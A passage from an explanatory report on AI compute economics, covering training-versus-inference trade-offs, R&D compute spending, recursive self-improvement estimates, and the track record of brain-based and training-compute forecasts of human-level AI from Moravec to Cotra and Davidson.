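Each tenfold rise in running cost adds 18 to 20 percentage points. A tenfold rise in training compute has a similarly steady effect in the middle of a benchmark's S-curve.

The table applies only when something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can recognize a right answer. Otherwise, the user might take the most common answer, but this doesn't help on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake. Teams of agents, which are copies of a model working on parts of one task, are limited in other ways because they can duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for earlier ones.

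The exponents collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* give a rough exchange rate between training and inference. The paper treats AI labour as $C^{\gamma}K$, where $K$ is inference compute, $C$ is $e$ raised to the model's ECI score, and $\gamma$ is between 0.15 and 0.3. It also takes $C$ to grow as training compute to the power 6.5. Ten times the training compute is then worth

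$$10^{6.5\gamma} \approx 9 \text{ to } 90$$

times the inference compute. The values of $\gamma$ rest on a 2023 study, before reasoning models existed, so the true rate may now be quite different. The trade also depends on use. A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer, so long reasoning suits a few hard research problems better than billions of simple questions.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

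OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, yet Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less training compute, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same spending on post-training could give equal overall performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch AI suspects that the company lacked the time, experimental compute and post-training data, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner.

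GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that comes to $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used a figure at least seven times higher, $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

Training compute's share of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is negative, and software's share is more than 100%. This arithmetic is correct but explains the improvement poorly, because it leaves out the contributions of data and other compute. The reasoning techniques are a new method, and in Epoch AI's example they account for the whole saving. But they work only with a large supply of checkable tasks, which are data, and part of their benefit comes from longer answers, which use inference compute. GPT-5 may also have learned from text written by a larger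 model, in which case the calculation omits that model's training compute.

In short, a new algorithm made compute worth buying for uses outside the main training run. Forecasters who tracked only the size of training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

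### Most research compute goes to experiments

Before a final training run, developers test ideas on models of several sizes, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the cost of released models with total research and development (R&D) spending on compute at three companies. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, come from their stock market listing documents and cover roughly a year ending in mid or late 2025.

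| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computing operations is probably smaller. The OpenAI total also depends on press reports and on Epoch AI's assumption about how the company spread some costs over time.

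Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to test this idea. MiniMax's share fits it, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to imitate the model. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if its video models are left out.

Credit is hard to divide between compute and algorithms because researchers found many of the better methods by running experiments, which require compute. A company with more chips can train a larger model and also test more ideas about how to train it.

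### How much compute past inventions needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training inventions used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer experiments took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, less than 1/7,000 of the compute GPT-3 later used. A quarter of the inventions took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same calculations faster, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model, though some needed many chips for a short test.

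Barnett also found that about half of the inventions would have been possible if developers had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. The compute used to develop new inventions has grown 2.5-fold a year, about half as fast as frontier training compute.

The study counts only published successes. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and the earlier work that each invention built on, which helps explain how companies can spend billions on experiments when those in individual papers seem to need little compute. It also gives every invention equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in efficiency to two changes. One, the transformer, falls well within Barnett's compute caps. The other, a better split between parameters and training text, came from the Chinchilla study, whose final model alone took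 $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Researchers with less compute might have reached the same result, but the study as DeepMind ran it would have exceeded the caps.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute $K$ and research labour $L$ into one measure of effort:

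$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

In this formula $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and is unrelated to the exponent used for inference. If $\gamma$ is one half and both inputs start at one unit, raising labour 100-fold raises effort about 30-fold when $\sigma$ is 2. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double effort, and no number of extra researchers could more than double it.

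Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that they are good substitutes.

A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and each one gets more expensive as frontier models grow. The estimate for this version was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

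The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

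### If training compute stopped growing

Growth in frontier compute may slow within a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's stock only until the company uses most of the world's chips. After that, fourfold growth would require global investment to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

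One reason to expect software progress to slow as well is that some of the most valuable designs need scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until $A$ reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

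The need for experiments is a separate constraint, and it might ease if training runs stopped growing. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company whose research compute kept growing could then run more frontier-sized experiments every year. If research compute stopped growing too, the constraint would not ease. Better algorithms alone wouldn't help in this version, because they make the experiments and the frontier models more efficient by the same factor.

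There are also reasons to expect progress to continue. Many of the inventions Barnett studied took little compute to develop, and researchers can often predict the results of large runs from small ones. Better data and training environments may depend less on scale than new architectures do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers could find experiments that use less compute or turn to methods that need less of it.

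AI systems could also do much more of the research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens. If AI matched top researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of about 20 million of them, to within a factor of ten.

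Whether such a workforce would accelerate progress depends on the returns to research, $r$. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. If AI does the research, better software also enlarges the workforce, and progress speeds up when $r$ is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ from three fields of AI, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

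That calculation ignores limits on compute and data, and the uncertainty ranges for two of the three fields include values below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from using existing designs at larger scale. In that case, $r$ would be lower once compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out progress in post-training, and including it would raise $r$.

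*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes returns of 1 and calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, over a period in which Anthropic's models improved by 16 points. That is 9% per point, and the paper considers even this figure too high.

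But the threshold is sensitive to $r$. If $r$ is 1.9, the same formula gives about 8%, which the engineers' figure would already exceed. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and according to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising as AI takes over more of the work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

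Epoch AI's Anson Ho leans towards thinking that compute is a strong bottleneck, but not one that rules out a rapid acceleration. He puts the chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research at about 15%. A more modest speed-up seems more likely, because automated researchers could still improve data, post-training and the use of existing chips even if the largest training runs stayed the same size.

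## Forecasts of human-level AI from the speed of the brain

Decades before the first scaling laws for language models, researchers compared computers with the brain to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, then extended the trend in the price of computing to find the year when a machine of that speed would exist or become affordable. They expressed the brain's speed in FLOP per second or in the roughly comparable "instructions per second" used for older computers.

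### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made forecasts of this kind for 30 years. In the 1970s he estimated that the brain performs about $10^{12}$ switching operations a second. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the same decade, suggested that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

For the 1988 book *Mind Children* he used a different method, which he refined in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He started with the retina, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

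$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9, \qquad 10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second.}$$

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that the 1988 figure was ten times lower because Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In 1988 he forecast $10^{13}$ operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he expected $10^{14}$ for $1,000 before 2030. The new target required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but the date hardly moved because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

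Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose machine running $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second, which is 1/30 of that estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that share and many other values would have seemed just as plausible.

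### Kurzweil and Bostrom

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied $10^{14}$ connections by 200 calculations per second each to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by around 2020, and repeated the forecast in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). He thought the software would take until 2029.

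His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, lowered the figure to $10^{16}$, based on simulations of several brain regions. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005), fits a curve to the calculations per second that $1,000 bought during the twentieth century:

$$S = 10^{\,6.00 \times (20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} \,-\, 11.00}$$

Setting $S$ to $10^{16}$ gives the year 2023. The year appears in an exponent within an exponent, so the growth rate rises over time. Under the formula, computing power per dollar is more than doubling every year by 2023.

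The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his forecast on the fastest supercomputers instead of cheap machines. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses Moravec's $10^{14}$ operations per second as its lower estimate of the brain's speed. For the upper estimate, Bostrom multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to about $10^{17}$. The fastest machine in December 1997 did $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by 2012.

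### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough estimate of this kind is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods.

The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the work of the brain's parts. He estimates that the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses and that each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. Modelling what determines whether each neuron fires gives the same range.

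The second method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, as Moravec did. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it anticipates motion and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ for the whole brain. Scaling up from the visual cortex instead gives $10^{13}$ to about $3 \times 10^{17}$.

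Carlsmith's third method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information. By that limit, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ ordinary FLOP per second. The fourth method, which he discusses only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. He concludes that, more likely than not, $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed at under 10%.

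### Did the hardware arrive on time?

The forecasts of supercomputer speed were very good. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second by 2005, according to Bostrom's postscript from that year, and IBM's Summit passed $10^{17}$ in 2018. The fastest system in June 2026 was China's LineShine, at $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ (TOP500, 2026), which is 22,000 times Moravec's figure for the brain. It has about 45,000 processors, so three of them together exceed that figure.

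Whether the forecasts for cheap machines have come true depends on how much computing power they set as the target. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, costs very roughly $35,000 and does about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI training. That is about $6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second per $1,000, or a little over $10^{14}$ in 1998 dollars. Moravec's forecast has roughly come true, a few years early. However, the chip is specialized for multiplying tables of numbers, and an ordinary $1,000 processor is still far short of his target.

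| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10^{13}$ | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | exceeded tenfold by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ | $1,000 | before 2030 | roughly reached by 2026 |
| Bostrom, lower | $10^{14}$ | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper | $10^{17}$ | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
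| Kurzweil, 1999 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | $1,000 | about 2020 | over 1,000 times too slow in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $10^{16}$ | $1,000 | about 2023 | about 100 times too slow in 2026 |

Kurzweil's forecast was wrong because growth in computing power per dollar slowed instead of speeding up. At the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, 1.5-fold a year, closing the remaining hundredfold gap would take another 11 years.

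### Did ability follow?

Carlsmith gives three examples of what matching the brain would mean: solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The best models of late 2026 can do the first and the third, but METR found that they are still much weaker at operating a computer by sight and at designing AI evaluations. AI has therefore matched people at much, but not all, mental work.

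The delay between hardware and ability depends on which machine we measure from. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in 2005, some 20 years before models could do software tasks that take a person many hours. They passed Bostrom's upper figure only about eight years before that point. Moravec's $1,000 machine arrived at about the same time as the ability.

Moravec's forecast for ability was also more cautious than his forecast for hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He pictured human skills as a landscape being flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The order has held up well for physical skills, but much less so for conversation. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Bostrom's of 2033 have not yet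 passed. Bostrom argued that superintelligence might arrive by then, but added in 2008 that he gave this less than a 50% chance.

### Three assumptions

All these forecasts assume that the brain's work can be expressed as a number of operations. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. That question has no single answer, but one can ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. Estimating how many operations would be enough to do the brain's job is still hard, because so little is known about how brains work. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

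Kurzweil replied that errors in the count hardly matter, because a thousandfold error would delay the date by only about eight years. That figure assumes his accelerating trend. With steady growth of 1.5-fold a year, the same error would delay the date by about 17 years, and Carlsmith's main range spans about 23 years of growth. The method can therefore still give a rough date despite the uncertainty about the brain.

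These forecasts also assume that a computer as fast as the brain could do what the brain does. But the computer would also need enough memory. Moravec put the brain's memory at about $10^{14}$ bytes, one for each synapse. By his figures, a B200 is about 20 times as fast as a brain but has only about 1/500 of the memory. Programs can also be more efficient than brains, and so need less speed. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that AI still needed a few great theoretical discoveries.

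The weakest assumption is that the software would follow soon after the hardware. Moravec's evidence was that AI programs ran on machines that executed about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, and that progress picked up once researchers got faster ones. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available. The answer matters because those machines differed in speed by a factor of thousands in 1998.

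Kurzweil and Bostrom expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. Kurzweil argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never compared its rate of growth with that of hardware or expressed it in years. New findings about the brain contributed little to today's software. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass in training, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly, yet developers still use it to train the largest models.

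### Running a model and training one

The forecasts left out the compute needed to create the software. A computer fast enough to run a trained model can be far too slow to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much.

The gap is even larger for language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion parameters for each token, so generating a token takes about $7 \times 10^9$ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 did $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. In principle it could have run this 2025 model at about 200 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. But training the model took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-3, and would have taken the same supercomputer more than 6,000 years. Even Blue Gene/L,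 which was faster than a brain by Moravec's estimate, would have needed almost 40 years.

Moravec expected training to take more computing power than running. He imagined factories where supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer would process the training data, and every robot would get a copy of the result. That is close to how developers work now, but he didn't account for the extra computing power when he forecast dates. A year on such a machine, at $10^{17}$ operations per second, comes to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is ten times GPT-3's training compute and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

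He also underestimated how much people would spend. He doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to creating one artificial human when there were already plenty of real humans. But a trained model can serve millions of people at once, so developers now spend far more than that on a single training run.

Carlsmith notes that counting training compute partly deals with the software problem too, because training turns compute and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures for the brain in a forecast based on training compute.

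### A 1998 researcher with a 2026 chip

Suppose an AI researcher in 1998 received one B200 and the software to operate it, but no later models or papers. By Moravec's estimate, the chip is 20 times as fast as a brain. The researcher would still have no human-level AI and no obvious way to make one. The transformer was 19 years away. The LSTM was a year old, but it makes poor use of large amounts of compute. The web was too small to supply the trillions of tokens that developers now use. Even with GPT-3's design and training text, training the model on this one chip would take about 11 years at 40% of peak speed.

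However, the B200 would make the search for better methods much faster. It could run the experiments behind the transformer, which Barnett estimates took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, in about 12 hours. The same experiments would take about 2,500 years on a typical AI researcher's machine of 1998, which Moravec put at 500 million instructions per second. The researcher would still have to think of the transformer, but hardly anyone in 1998 could have tested the idea at that scale. This supports Moravec's view that slow computers were holding the field back, and also explains why software didn't appear as soon as the hardware did.

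If the researcher received gpt-oss-20b along with the chip, it would work the same day.

### What the forecasters got right

Many experienced AI researchers of the 1990s scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades. According to Moravec, they found a few centuries more believable. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom argued that AI had made little progress because its computers were only about as powerful as an insect's brain, and that this would soon change. Their view was much closer to the truth, and they kept to it when there was little progress to support it. In both 2005 and 2008, Bostrom reported no major breakthrough in general AI.

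These forecasters succeeded partly by luck. They expected AI to copy the brain's methods and ignored the compute needed for training, and Kurzweil's hardware trend was wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s, which used much the same reasoning with a lower estimate of the brain's speed, were wrong by decades.

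## Forecasts of human-level AI from the compute needed for training

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, considered what it would take to train a human-level model as well as run one. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report probably shaped many AI safety researchers' expectations, and its assumptions can now be compared with six years of data.

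### Six estimates of the training compute

According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She made six estimates of that amount, called anchors, each assuming that the developer used 2020 methods.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs by the age of 32. Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second gives a total of about $10^{24}$ FLOP, only three times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra set the median much higher, at $10^{28}$ FLOP, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A lower median would also have implied that some existing AI systems had a good chance of being transformative.

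The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

Three more anchors describe a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain. The compute needed to train it is

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. $D$ is the number of training examples, which Cotra took from scaling laws. $H$, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost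 at once, whereas one learning to run a company by trial and error might wait months. Cotra considered $H$ the largest source of uncertainty. An hour-long horizon requires 3,600 times as much compute as a one-second horizon.

The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each training example lasts years.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
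|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low. The weighted average of the exponents is about 35, so the typical estimate is 11 to 12 orders of magnitude above the compute used to train GPT-3.

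### When developers could afford it

Cotra then projected that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would double every two years after that until it approached 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra also projected that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Hadshar sets out these projections, with quotations from the report, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

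Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the forecast.

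Together, the anchors and trends gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median to about 2040. The main reason was that she had pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build models that could do the other jobs. Code also provides plenty of training examples with short horizons. She also corrected her estimate of the computing power that a dollar bought in 2020, which had been almost ten times too low. She had used an older chip, ignored bulk discounts and assumed that training runs used less of the chips' peak speed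 than they did.

The Chinchilla result, however, pushed the forecast later. Cotra had set the model's size, $N$, by comparison with the brain and assumed that the data needed grew as $N^{0.8}$. Chinchilla implied that it should grow in proportion to $N$. If the two rules agree at one size, a model 1,000 times larger needs four times as much data under Chinchilla's rule. A discovery that made training more efficient therefore raised the estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI. This is a weakness of the method, because a developer wants a certain ability and doesn't need a brain-sized model in particular.

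### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's original trends don't speed up when AI starts helping with AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added this speed-up. It starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and estimates how long it would take to reach 100%. Davidson's best guess is that reaching 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%.

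At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take about ten years. In Davidson's model, growth speeds up because investors put in more money and AI does more of the research. Each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts the result at about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

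Davidson still had to guess how much compute training human-level AI would take, as Cotra did, and the date his model gives depends heavily on that guess. His central value was $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

### The direct approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" that estimates training compute without reference to the brain. The estimate is for a model whose writing is indistinguishable from a human expert's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A model that could write such papers could presumably do much of the research in them.

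The estimate comes from the scaling law. The reducible loss, $L - E$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text. It is also the average evidence, in log-odds, that each token of real text gives an ideal judge that the model did not write it. Going from even odds to 99% confidence takes $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ units of evidence, so the judge needs about

$$k \approx \frac{4.6}{L - E}$$

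tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, so 29 tokens would be enough. To fool the judge for 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss would have to be about 340 times smaller, which would take about $10^{38}$ FLOP.

Real readers are worse than an ideal judge at detecting machine-written text. If they need 50 times as much text, the estimated training requirement falls to about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The method therefore replaces uncertainty about the brain with uncertainty about how well people detect machine-written text, and it extends the scaling law far beyond any experiment. The estimate is best read as a rough upper limit, because training a model to do research may take less compute than training it to imitate text perfectly.

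### How the growth forecasts turned out

The blogger Scott Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong on software. They expected software efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's data showed growth of about 200%, enough to triple it annually.

Cotra's forecast for the size of training runs was accurate. Her original figures imply that $1 billion would buy $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ that year. She seems to have made two errors that cancelled out, overestimating both the price of computing and the amount developers would spend. With the corrected figure for computing per dollar that Hadshar cites from 2022, $1 billion would have bought about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, so developers needed less money than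 Cotra expected.

Superforecasters (people with very good records on earlier questions) did much worse on spending. In a 2022 tournament, they expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. At their predicted hardware price, that would buy about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which came out less than five months after the tournament closed. Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model and got a median date of about 2090. The superforecasters did expect faster software progress than Cotra, although their question covered only image recognition.

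The forecasts of growth after 2025 look less accurate than Alexander suggests. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to grow 1.4-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in total compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These totals include the cost of running models, but there is no sign of the slowdown Cotra expected.

### Reconciling the growth rates

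*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, says effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, while Davidson's model assumed 2.5-fold. Alexander, who draws on Crox's work, puts the two rates at 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold.

Crox and Alexander give similar figures for actual growth. Both assume that software improves threefold a year, but Crox combines this with four- to fivefold growth in physical compute, and Alexander with 3.6-fold growth.

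The expected rates seem to describe different periods. Cotra's trends after 2025 combine to give growth of 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year, in line with Crox's figure. For 2020 to 2025, she expected spending on the largest run to rise from $20 million to $1 billion. Combined with her other trends, that gives about 3.8-fold a year, close to Alexander's 3.6. But the review also uses 3.6 for the actual growth in physical compute, so the number may be a mistake.

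Sources also differ slightly on the original dates. Alexander gives Cotra's median as 2053, while Epoch AI gives 2052. Alexander gives a median of 2043 for Davidson's model, while Crox gives 2040, probably because Crox ran the model once with central values.

These differences in growth rate matter a great deal over 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the typical anchor. Crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The table shows how much each error contributes, with constant growth from 2020:

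| Physical compute, growth per year | Software, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Year it has risen by 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2051 |
| 1.9-fold | 3-fold | 5.7-fold | 2036 |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 5.2-fold | 2037 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 2031 |

Correcting either rate alone moves the date about 15 years earlier, so the errors in physical growth and software mattered about equally.

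Crox found that updating Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates moved its forecast only from 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander says. Crox also cut the compute needed for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ effective FLOP, which alone would have moved the forecast to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028. Crox's 2030 figure is an average over scenarios, most of which assume that growth slows.

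The lower requirement came from a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox estimated that those systems used about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP, then added most of the six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation in Davidson's model. Using existing AI as the comparison instead of the brain seems an improvement, but Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible for the 2.5% figure.

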